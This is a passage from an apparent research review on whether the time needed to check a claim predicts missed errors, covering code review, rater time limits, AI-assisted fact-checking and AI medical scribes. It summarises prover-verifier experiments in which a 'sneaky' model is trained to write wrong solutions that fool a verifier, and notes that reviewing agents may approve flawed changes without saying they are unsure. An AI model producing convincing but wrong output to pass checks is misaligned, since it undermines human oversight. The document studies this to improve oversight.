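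Kemerer and Paulk (2009) provide better evidence in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers time their own work and log their own errors. After they adjusted for developers' ability and other features of the process, review speed still had a significant effect on the share of errors removed. Developers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the errors in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs.

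This largely rules out the possibility that weak programmers both rush and miss errors. It also accounts for some differences between programs, since *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), an earlier dissertation on the same kind of data, identified program size as one factor in quality. It can't rule out that a programmer reads a particular program faster because it was easy to write and has few hidden errors. The developers were also reviewing their own work, so the results may not apply to people seeing the code for the first time.

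An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning reviewers to read the same code, with seeded errors, at different speeds, but no such experiment on code review seems to exist. Porter and colleagues (1997) randomised inspections at Lucent Technologies, but they varied the size and number of the teams rather than the pace, and found no significant effect on how many errors the inspections caught. Wen and colleagues limited the time people had to check a program, but gave everyone the same ten minutes.

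Reading faster probably causes reviewers to miss errors. A person who spends five seconds on a line can't trace much of what it does, and the effect in Kemerer and Paulk's data held up against the most obvious objection. The size of the effect is much less certain. The fall from 3.7% to 0.8% in Russell's figures is best read as an upper limit, because cleaner or simpler code probably explains some of it.

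### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review. Suppose a programmer with an AI agent submits 2,000 lines a day. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would need ten hours to read them. With only two hours, the colleague must read 1,000 lines an hour, or 3.6 seconds per line, which is faster than any of Russell's inspectors. If 2% of the lines contain an error and the colleague finds six errors an hour, they catch 12 of the 40. If the agent's output doubles, the colleague still catches 12 in the same two hours, and the number missed rises from 28 to 68.

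The figure of six errors an hour comes from people reading other people's code in the 1980s. Measurements comparing the time reviewers spend on AI-written code with the errors they miss in it are very hard to find. Meta's 35% reduction in delays with an automated system is a measure of neither reviewing time nor missed errors. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to 327 studies published up to 2025, cites work suggesting that AI help can increase the effort of checking, because reviewers also have to verify the AI's comments.

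In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argued that companies should stop requiring people to review most code changes. Agents should review them instead, with people stepping in when an agent is uncertain or when a change is risky, involves a new architecture or falls under regulations that make a named person accountable. Monperrus considers it a dead end for people to review all the code AI writes, because there is more of it than they can read and its errors are subtle. The code looks plausible, so finding the errors takes more careful reading than reviewers are willing to do, and they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.

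Monperrus adds that agents can serve the other purposes of review, such as enforcing a consistent style and explaining changes to colleagues. An agent can read the whole program, its tests and its history, and can also run the code. By late 2025, the best agents could resolve more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects, up from under 2% about two years earlier. Citing Sadowski and colleagues, Monperrus says human review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, but the 3.2 hours a week that their study recorded at Google is 8% of a forty-hour week.

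The arithmetic of reading speed supports the point about volume. It gives less support to the idea that hurried review is worthless, because Russell's inspectors found about as many errors per hour at 750 lines an hour as at 150. At that rate, a reviewer with two hours would still find about a dozen errors, and the useful question would be which lines to review. That changes if errors in AI-written code are much harder to see, as Monperrus believes. But Monperrus's paper synthesises earlier work and has no new data, so it can't show how much harder they are.

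Monperrus also concedes that an agent may silently approve a change where a person would have said they were unsure, and that it may overlook mistakes typical of models in its own family. Monperrus proposes requiring several different agents to agree before a change is approved, and training agents to report when they are uncertain. Agreement helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. The teams of three human inspectors found fewer errors than independent searches would have, and models trained on similar data could share more blind spots than three colleagues do.

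Opponents of full automation place more weight on what people learn from reviews. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues argue that automating review risks losing most of its social benefits, such as passing on knowledge and sharing responsibility for the code. Yang and colleagues favour a partnership between people and AI, and warn that junior developers could lose skills. They also cite a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce errors as reviewed ones. The finding doesn't show that the reviewer has to be human, and changes that skip review may be riskier to begin with because they were made in a hurry.

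The projects that Nichols studied give some support to keeping both automated and human checks. Every static analysis tool found errors that other methods had missed, and developers said the tools let them ignore some kinds of error and concentrate on others. Yet at organisation A, peer inspection then removed 68% of the remaining errors. Those tools were far less capable than today's agents, so a person who inspects code after an agent has checked it may find much less. The dispute depends on how much less, and Monperrus gives no estimate. Until someone measures it, the case for dropping human review is plausible for routine changes with good tests, where a missed error is easy to fix, and weak for code where one missed error can do serious harm. NASA, for instance, still requires its project managers to carry out peer reviews or inspections of software plans and requirements, and to report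 the results.

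## What happens to accuracy when raters are given a time limit

Code review records can't show whether reading faster makes people miss errors, because reviewers mostly choose their own pace. Researchers can test the first step of the argument, that shorter time limits lead to more missed errors, by having people judge the same items under different limits.

A time limit may stop raters from reaching the evidence, and it may make them more willing to accept (or reject) claims they haven't finished checking. It can also improve their work by keeping them focused on the task.

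### Questions that take more than 45 seconds

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected answers to the same questions with and without a time limit. Their dataset has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. (Wen and colleagues later used it in their experiment on feedback training.)

In the timed version, people read the question and the options for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to see the passage. It stayed on the screen for 40 seconds, and they could skim it or search it for keywords. They then had 5 more seconds to answer. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 170 words in 40 seconds, or 3% to 11% of a passage. In the untimed version, people read the whole passage and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

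With the time limit, people answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Without it, 91.2% of individual answers matched the gold label. That figure is slightly inflated because the same people's votes helped set the gold labels. Pang and colleagues therefore had three new people answer each of 367 questions without a limit, and the majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. But a majority vote corrects some individual mistakes, so 91.2% is still the fairer comparison with 48.2%.

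The drop is large partly because the question writers earned a bonus for each clear question that most of the timed people got wrong. The 48.2% accuracy under time limits is therefore weak evidence of how people would do on ordinary questions. But the timed people were making an effort, since they scored 83.8% on control questions that a quick search could settle, such as who spoke a certain line.

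If people who didn't find the evidence guessed at random, a score of 48.2% means they found it for only 31% of the questions, compared with 88% without a time limit. Even 31% may be too high, because the options make the right answer much easier to guess. A language model that never saw the passages chose the right option 43.3% of the time.

Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if at least three of the five timed people got it wrong, while most of the untimed people agreed on an answer and found the question clear. This hard subset contains 49.9% of the questions. The rule uses time directly as a measure of checkability, since it sorts questions by whether a typical person can get them right in 45 seconds.

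The sorting is rough because each question had only five timed people. If every question had the same 48.2% chance of a correct timed answer, at least three of the five would fail on 53% of the questions by chance, so the even split doesn't show that the questions differ. The new untimed people provide better evidence that they do, since their majority vote was wrong on 10.9% of the hard questions and 3.0% of the others. The 45-second test detected a real difference between questions, but that difference wasn't only in the time they required, because many of the hard questions were also harder for people who had read everything.

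The hard questions are not easy to recognise by how much text they require. Readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the others needed at least a third of the passage. They also hardly agreed with one another about this (Krippendorff's α = 0.12). Estimating how much someone has to read seems to be a poor substitute for timing them.

Average timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because people got better at searching. So a question from the first round was more likely to be in the hard subset than an equally difficult one from the last round.

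### Accepting more when time is short

Yes-or-no judgments can show whether hurrying makes raters more likely to accept a claim, which multiple-choice questions can't. Rahbariasl (2018) used them to test this in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*. Forty-eight people each judged whether 120 newspaper articles were relevant to given search topics. Each person worked under limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per article, in a balanced order. Professional assessors had judged half the articles relevant.

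The claim to check is that an article is relevant, and a hit means correctly accepting that claim:

| Time limit | Average time used | Hits | False positives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9 seconds | 68% | 30% | 70% |
| 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 64% | 26% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 17 seconds | 64% | 23% | 72% |

(A small statistical adjustment to the hits and false positives means that they don't exactly reproduce the accuracy.)

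Rahbariasl concludes that time limits have little effect on the quality of judgments, because the differences in accuracy could easily be chance. But people accepted about 30% more of the irrelevant articles with 15 seconds than with 60, and that difference is very unlikely to be chance. Accuracy barely changed because they also accepted slightly more of the relevant articles.

Overall accuracy can be even more misleading when most claims are correct, as in the answers of a good AI model. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are correct and raters have the hit and false positive rates in the table. Their accuracy is 68% with 15 seconds and 65% with 60 seconds, so the hurried raters look better even though they miss 30% more errors. But the difference in hits could be chance, and real raters would probably accept more claims if they knew that most were correct.

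Signal detection theory, which Rahbariasl also uses, separates how well people can tell right from wrong claims from how willing they are to accept a claim. The measure of the first is d′ = z(hits) − z(false positives), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It rose from 1.12 with 15 seconds to 1.29 with 60, a difference that could be due to chance. Willingness to accept fell with more time, and this change was statistically much clearer. People accepted about 49% of the articles with 15 seconds and 44% with 60. Rahbariasl reports that willingness rose, because the thesis leaves out the minus sign in the usual formula for it.

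These measures can't fully separate a change in how willing raters are to accept an article from a failure to reach the evidence against it. For one topic, human smuggling, an article was relevant only if it described an incident involving at least ten people. A hurried rater may see that an article is about smuggling and accept it before reading that there were four people in the van. The rater then accepts more wrong claims because the evidence against them takes longer to find, even if the rater's standards haven't changed.

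The experiment provides some evidence for this explanation. For half of the sets of articles, people saw only the paragraph that software had chosen as the most relevant. With 15 seconds, their hit rate was 71% with the paragraph and 64% with the full article, but their false positive rate was almost the same, at 31% and 30%. Seeing only the paragraph helped them recognise relevant articles but not irrelevant ones. An AI answer that quotes only the evidence in its favour could have a similar effect on its raters.

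Raters went over the 15-second limit on only 18% of the articles, but on average they used about half as much time as they did under the 60-second limit. They seem to pace themselves by the limit, so they can rush a check even when they finish before time runs out.

### When a limit improves judgments

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that time limits improved judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search topic, with 25 to 30 seconds per document working best. This seems to contradict the first link, but the details suggest another explanation.

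Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives a fuller account of the four experiments. Online workers in the United States and India rated documents on a four-level scale, from not relevant to highly relevant. The researchers compared the workers' majority votes with earlier expert ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

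Without a limit, half of the judgments took 13 seconds or less, so a 30-second limit gave most workers more time than they would have used. Judgments that took about 5 to 25 seconds agreed with the experts' judgments more than very quick or very slow ones did. Maddalena suggests that too much time may lead to distraction or attract lazy workers.

The researchers tried two kinds of limit. Under a maximum, workers could answer and move on whenever they liked. Under an exact time, they had to stay on the document until the time was up. The agreement with the expert ratings was:

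| Time for each document | Workers in the United States | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The maximum limits made almost no difference. Accuracy clearly improved when American workers had to stay for the full 30 seconds. An exact time sets both a minimum and a maximum, and the improvement seems to have come mostly from the minimum, which suggests that it helped to stop people from answering too soon. It is unclear why the Indian workers didn't benefit in the same way.

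Very short limits lowered quality. In another of the experiments, documents disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, though workers could still answer afterwards. For American workers, agreement was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. The score at 30 seconds was probably low because those documents always came first, when workers were still getting used to the topic. Practice may also have raised the 3-second score.

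The evidence that 25 to 30 seconds is best is weaker. The researchers tested ten exact times from 6 to 50 seconds and allotted 150 seconds of working time to each document at every setting, enough for 25 judgments of 6 seconds, 5 of 30 seconds or 3 of 50 seconds. American workers' agreement was 0.54 at 6 seconds, 0.46 at 10, 0.61 at 30 and 0.48 at 50. Scores this uneven contain a lot of noise, and the drop at 50 seconds may partly reflect the smaller number of judgments. When the researchers used three judgments at every setting, quality rose until about 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off.

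Quality was lowest on the two most technical topics, eye damage from ultraviolet light and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena thinks time limits may suit general topics better. These results fit the first link if most of the documents needed less than 30 seconds.

### The same limit with different solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the time limit at 45 seconds and varied the solutions people had to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct. Models from the GPT-4 family wrote the solutions at different points in their training, and each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model. They collected 15,983 verdicts and excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing.

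In the first kind of training, the model earned a reward only for right answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them less accurately and took longer to reach correct verdicts. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

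Those errors include both rejecting correct solutions and accepting wrong ones, and people may well reject a solution they can't follow. The number of wrong solutions they accepted could therefore have risen by more or less than the total number of errors. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

This result shows that training can make the same kind of problem harder to check in the same amount of time, which is one way the third link could fail. The training used no human ratings, so the result doesn't show what feedback training does.

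Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. The training alternates between two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

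The verifier's next training set then includes the prover's convincing wrong solutions, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

The contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they could judge these solutions about as well as the ones the model wrote before training, though the model now solved many more problems. The model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

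Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, as the flaws in the solutions grew more subtle. This result is less reliable because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in the later rounds, although practice should have raised it. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

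*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a later paper, proposes avoiding the legibility tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second, called a translator, to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The first model then doesn't have to give up accuracy for clarity. The method is meant to produce solutions that less capable AI systems can check, and human raters with a 45-second limit may need something different.

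The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues also can't show how accuracy depends on the time limit, because the main study tested only one. With three minutes per solution, the contractors might have judged the confusing solutions as accurately as the clear ones, or they might still have been unable to follow the confusing ones.

### Recent experiments on AI outputs

Very few experiments have people check AI outputs under several time limits, and none from 2025 or 2026 seem to do so for single claims. Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve to error rates at seven or more time limits, a method that would suit checking AI outputs, but they used it on small crowdsourcing tasks. Lijo varied how many lookups a checker could make, but the checker was an AI.

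In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers to critical thinking questions were correct. The study varied the length of the answers but didn't control reading time, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the extra time and effort longer answers take. The paper recommends that future studies limit the time or record how long people look at each answer.

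In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants up to five minutes per claim. They saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI's verdict and two documents they could open. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones.

The limit probably cut few of these checks short. The whole session, including instructions and questionnaires, took just under 30 minutes on average, which leaves less than four minutes per claim. Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. Everyone had the same limit, so the results don't show how many incorrect verdicts people would have accepted with a limit of one minute or twenty.

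Warren and colleagues added the time limit after a pilot without one, in which people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. They also changed the question, which had originally asked whether the claim was true. Two further pilot participants then paid more attention to the AI. This is weak evidence that a limit may change what people read as well as how much, because there were only five pilot participants and the researchers made both changes at once.

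Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied the time limit in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, but with only two levels and a different kind of task. They randomly assigned 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision, based on documents that differed in relevance and trustworthiness. Some people could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all.

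Zhi and colleagues found that people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began on their own when given 10 minutes, but worse ones when given 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began on their own but hardly helped those who had started with the chatbot. The study measured essay quality, not how often people accepted wrong claims. If the same pattern holds for checking, extra time may help raters less when they read the AI's answer first, because they could spend it building on the answer instead of testing it.

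## When a short or long check misleads about checkability

The third link of the argument is that checking time predicts where missed errors lie. This requires the time to reflect how hard a claim is to check, but a check may be short because the checker gave up, or long because the checker was careful or new to the subject. Tools that help people check AI answers are a good way to study this because they change how long a check takes without changing the claims.

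### Short checks that miss more errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, covering the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A language model had written these to sound plausible, for example by moving a Scottish study to Alberta, Canada.

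The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three kinds of support. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| Support | Average time | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
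| Retrieved passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. For every 100 answers, people with the full article gave 85.7 correct verdicts and accepted 71.5 answers. Both totals include the right answers they accepted, so the difference of 14.2 is the number of wrong answers they rejected minus the number of wrong answers they accepted. Those two numbers add up to 30, so people rejected 22.1 of the 30 wrong answers, or 74%.

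By checking time alone, the answers were easiest to check with the explanation, but people who saw it missed about 59% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people who had the article. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because the explanation also led people to accept nearly all the right answers. People who had the retrieved passages took less time than people who had the full article and caught wrong answers at least as often, but they rejected more of the right answers (16%, compared with 9%).

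Irons and colleagues analysed times for correct judgments only, so if somebody accepted a wrong answer after five seconds, that time is not in the average. In the explanation group, about 85% of the correct judgments were acceptances of right answers, so the 25.4-second average is mostly the time people took to accept a right answer. The researchers also excluded articles that participants finished in under 30 seconds or for which they hardly opened the support, which probably removed some of the people who gave up soonest.

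An exploratory analysis also compared accuracy and acceptance, though not time, by type of answer. For simple answers, such as the location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers (lists or summaries), people with the explanation were less accurate than people with the full article, and they accepted far more answers than either of the other groups. People may therefore rely on an explanation most when checking for themselves would take the most work.

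The explanations may have been unusually misleading. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against the wrong ones. They also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. People would probably miss fewer errors with a tool that really looked for them.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is the fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues cite. It used explanations in which ChatGPT tried to reach the right verdict, and ChatGPT did so for 78% of the claims. The researchers had 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each kind of support, judge 20 claims each without a time limit. Half the claims were false, and all came from a dataset of claims that people had written to fool others.

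People who read ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia took 2.53 minutes per claim and were right 73% of the time. Those who read ChatGPT's explanation took 1.01 minutes and were right 74% of the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with the paragraphs and 49% for people with no help on the same claims. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so their checking times didn't indicate whether an explanation was wrong.

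Si and colleagues tried two remedies. Showing ChatGPT's arguments for both sides raised accuracy to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it had been right. People shown the explanation together with the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes, the longest of any condition, but their accuracy on claims with wrong explanations was only 43%. The extra reading time did not clearly undo the effect of a convincing wrong explanation.

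### Highlights, links and citations

Two later studies report both time and missed errors for other kinds of support. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to a maths or reading question. Some saw answers in which the model had highlighted the key facts from the question, and others saw the same answers without highlights. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

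| Study | Support | Average time | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | No highlights | 62 seconds | 28% |
| *HoT* | Highlights | 47 seconds | 45% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 53 seconds | 78% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 63 seconds | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links | 83 seconds | 68% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | 86 seconds | 77% |

(The times from *HoT* cover all answers, and those from Kim and colleagues cover wrong answers only. Acceptance is high in the second study partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.)

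Highlights made checks shorter and worse, while links made them longer and better, as one would expect if spending more time helps people catch errors. But people who had both an explanation and links took the longest and still accepted almost as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer.

When people clicked on at least one link, they spent about twice as long on the question but still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they ignored the links. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so many people spent time on good evidence and accepted the error anyway. The difference in acceptance may partly reflect differences between people who clicked and people who didn't, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked.

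A shorter check can also work just as well. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the evidence was one click away in the same window. People who saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than people who also saw an explanation (55% to 57%). But the groups did not clearly differ in how many incorrect verdicts they used.

In everyday use, people often don't check a chatbot's references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system it tested, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten models and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. A reader who only notices a link, or only confirms that the page exists, spends almost no time. Some people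 may also think the system has done the checking for them, as did one of the eight AI users Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), who interpreted a high confidence rating that way.

Researchers can correct for abandoned checks if they record whether the checker opened the evidence and include wrong claims with gold labels. They can then treat a verdict from someone who never looked at the evidence as a check that was cut off at that time. They can also adjust times for the errors people missed. If the average times in Irons and colleagues' study also apply to wrong answers, and the exponential detection curve holds, the mean time to find an error is 34 seconds with the full article, 20 with the passages and 49 with the explanation. The explanation was the fastest kind of support before this adjustment and is the slowest after it.

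These numbers are rough because the recorded times come mostly from right answers. The adjustment also assumes that people would find more errors if they kept looking, but they may not if an explanation has already convinced them.

### Checks with no natural end

Some checks have no obvious place to stop. To know whether a clinical note leaves out anything important, a doctor has to consider everything the patient and clinician said and decide what belonged in the note. Checking whether the note gives the right dose is different, because the doctor can find the dose in a transcript of the consultation, compare the two and finish.

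*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines such errors in the draft notes that AI scribes produce from medical consultations. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. A language model then searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 suspected errors passed its filter for importance. Two models from different companies reviewed each one, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third settled disagreements. This panel confirmed 618, or about 10%.

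| Suspected error | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility presented as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

The panel most often confirmed points that a reviewer can settle by looking at the text. In one case, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. The categories with the lowest confirmation rates require judgment about what a note should contain or how firmly it should state something. Checking the claim that an inquiry blamed a bridge's closure "mainly" on maintenance requires the same kind of judgment.

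These percentages are not detection rates, since a low one could mean that few of the suspected omissions were real errors. To find out why the panel had rejected so many, Fox and colleagues had a model classify 40 of the rejections. In 65% of cases, the missing fact was unimportant or did not belong in that kind of note, and in another 25%, it appeared elsewhere in the note. The model classified 7.5% as wrongly rejected.

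The standard of review affected the share of suspected errors confirmed much more than the number of reviewers did. In a sample of 1,295, one model confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, which was to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Using the full panel instead of the one model raised the strict figure by only one percentage point. For text under the wrong heading, the confirmed share rose from 4.3% with the panel to 88.5% under the lenient instruction. Rereading the transcript would not settle which standard is right, so the time a reviewer spends on such a claim is a poor measure of how checkable it is.

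Part of the problem with omissions is how the reviewer poses the question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by the same team (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested AI judges on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges assessed each note against the transcript. When the error was an addition or alteration, they rated the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When it was an omission, they rated the flawed note lower only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Asking a judge eight times instead of once made little difference, so repeating the same open-ended search doesn't solve the problem.

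Turning the question into a list helped. One method extracted the facts from the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told a model to follow the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, while the best of the original designs had flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Reasoning effort also mattered. When the model had no reasoning budget, the single prompt did little better than chance on the paired notes. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

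Checking a note against a list of facts has a definite end, so researchers can time it. The consultations in the companion paper had roughly 25 to 33 core facts each. At ten seconds a fact, a person would need four to six minutes to check them all. Clinicians took a similar time, 4.5 minutes on average, to edit an AI draft in a simulation described in *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes. But someone has to write the list, and if it leaves out a fact, the checker may not notice that the note leaves it out too.

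Written criteria can help with judgments of importance. When two models graded how serious each missing fact was without such criteria, Cohen's kappa for their agreement was only 0.18. With written criteria, it was 0.66. Some of that gain may come from the two comparisons using different pairs of models and different sets of facts.

People may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third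 of each. *For the record* still describes omissions as particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. The experiment included only four flawed replies, so it can't rule that out.

### Times that depend on the checker

The same claim can take a specialist seconds and a newcomer an hour. Suppose a nurse and an accountant each check a claim about a drug dose and a claim about a tax rule, and both get everything right:

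| | Drug dose | Tax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 20 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Accountant | 360 seconds | 40 seconds |

The dose is quicker to check for the nurse and the tax rule is quicker for the accountant, so neither claim is quicker to check in general. A model that gives each claim one time intensity and each person one speed can't describe this. Fitted to these four times, it predicts that the dose takes the nurse 81 seconds and the accountant 89, but the real times are 20 and 360. Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating times separately for each kind of checker and using each estimate only for that kind.

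This matters for AI raters because a company may measure checking times with specialists and then collect ratings from generalists. Irons and colleagues also warn that professional data curators might be less inclined to accept a model's explanation than the study's participants, who came from the general public.

Direct evidence on how expertise changes checking time is scarce. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 AI drafts and found one that described a splint and dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This fits the idea that inexperienced people miss more, but it is only one physician missing one error, and no time was recorded for the check.

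Careful people also take longer than hasty ones, which is one reason to compare people's times at the same level of accuracy. But slower checkers are not always more accurate. In Si and colleagues' study, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated overall (r = 0.10). Among people who saw only an explanation, longer times went with lower accuracy (r = −0.54), perhaps because confusion slowed people down.

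### Claims that nobody can settle

A long check may also mean that the evidence does not exist. In one consultation from the scribe census, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the recording was inaudible at that point. The note stated that the patient was allergic to aspirin. Nobody can tell from the recording whether that is true, so the time spent checking depends only on when the reviewer gives up. But a reviewer can quickly reject the narrower claim that the recording supports an aspirin allergy, which is enough to show that the note should not have stated one.

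Rewording does not help when experts disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. Without a verdict that experts accept, we cannot measure how accurate checkers are. The discharge-note study found six omissions in its 50 AI drafts, but 58% of the notes that physicians wrote by hand for the same cases left out the same items, so it is unclear whether those omissions were errors.

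Checking time is therefore still a usable proxy when people give up early or differ in skill, provided that researchers also measure missed errors and analyze different kinds of checkers separately. For omissions, it is only as good as the list of facts to check. Judgments of importance and emphasis need an agreed standard first, and checking time then measures how hard that standard is to apply. Checking time can't measure claims that have no evidence or agreed standard, so researchers should report them separately instead of recording them as very slow checks.

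## How to test whether checking cost predicts missed errors

A direct test needs to record how long each claim takes to check, whether it is right, and whether a hurried rater accepts it. Wen and colleagues came closest to this. They compared hurried verdicts with gold labels before and after feedback training. However, they studied whole answers and programs rather than single claims, and they did not measure how long people would need without a time limit. A new study could keep much of their design and add that measurement.

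### Collecting the data

The researchers would give the same prompts to two versions of a model, one from before feedback training and one from after. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote each answer would split it into claims by a written rule. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that how evaluators split an answer determines which statements get a verdict and the denominator of the error rate. For example, if only "mainly" is wrong in the sentence about the cause of the bridge's closure, the sentence's error rate is one third when it counts as three claims and 100% when it counts as one.

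Checkers with no time limit would then measure how long each claim takes to check. They can stop as soon as they find a contradiction, so wrong claims may look quicker to check than right ones. To prevent this, the researchers could give half of the checkers a right version of each claim and the other half a wrong version, then average the times the two groups need to reach a set accuracy. The average would measure how long it takes to check an answer to the question (when did the bridge open?), whichever answer the model gave, so it would still apply to the trained model, whose summary may give a different date. If a check ends without a verdict, the researchers would treat the time spent as a minimum.

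Experts other than the raters would set the gold labels, and their mistakes can make the study count missed errors that didn't happen. Suppose the experts label 40 of 800 correct, hard-to-check claims as wrong, and hurried raters accept 36 of those 40. The study would count 36 missed errors even though the raters were right. Experts probably make the most mistakes on the claims that take longest to check, which would make checking time and effort look like a better predictor than it is.

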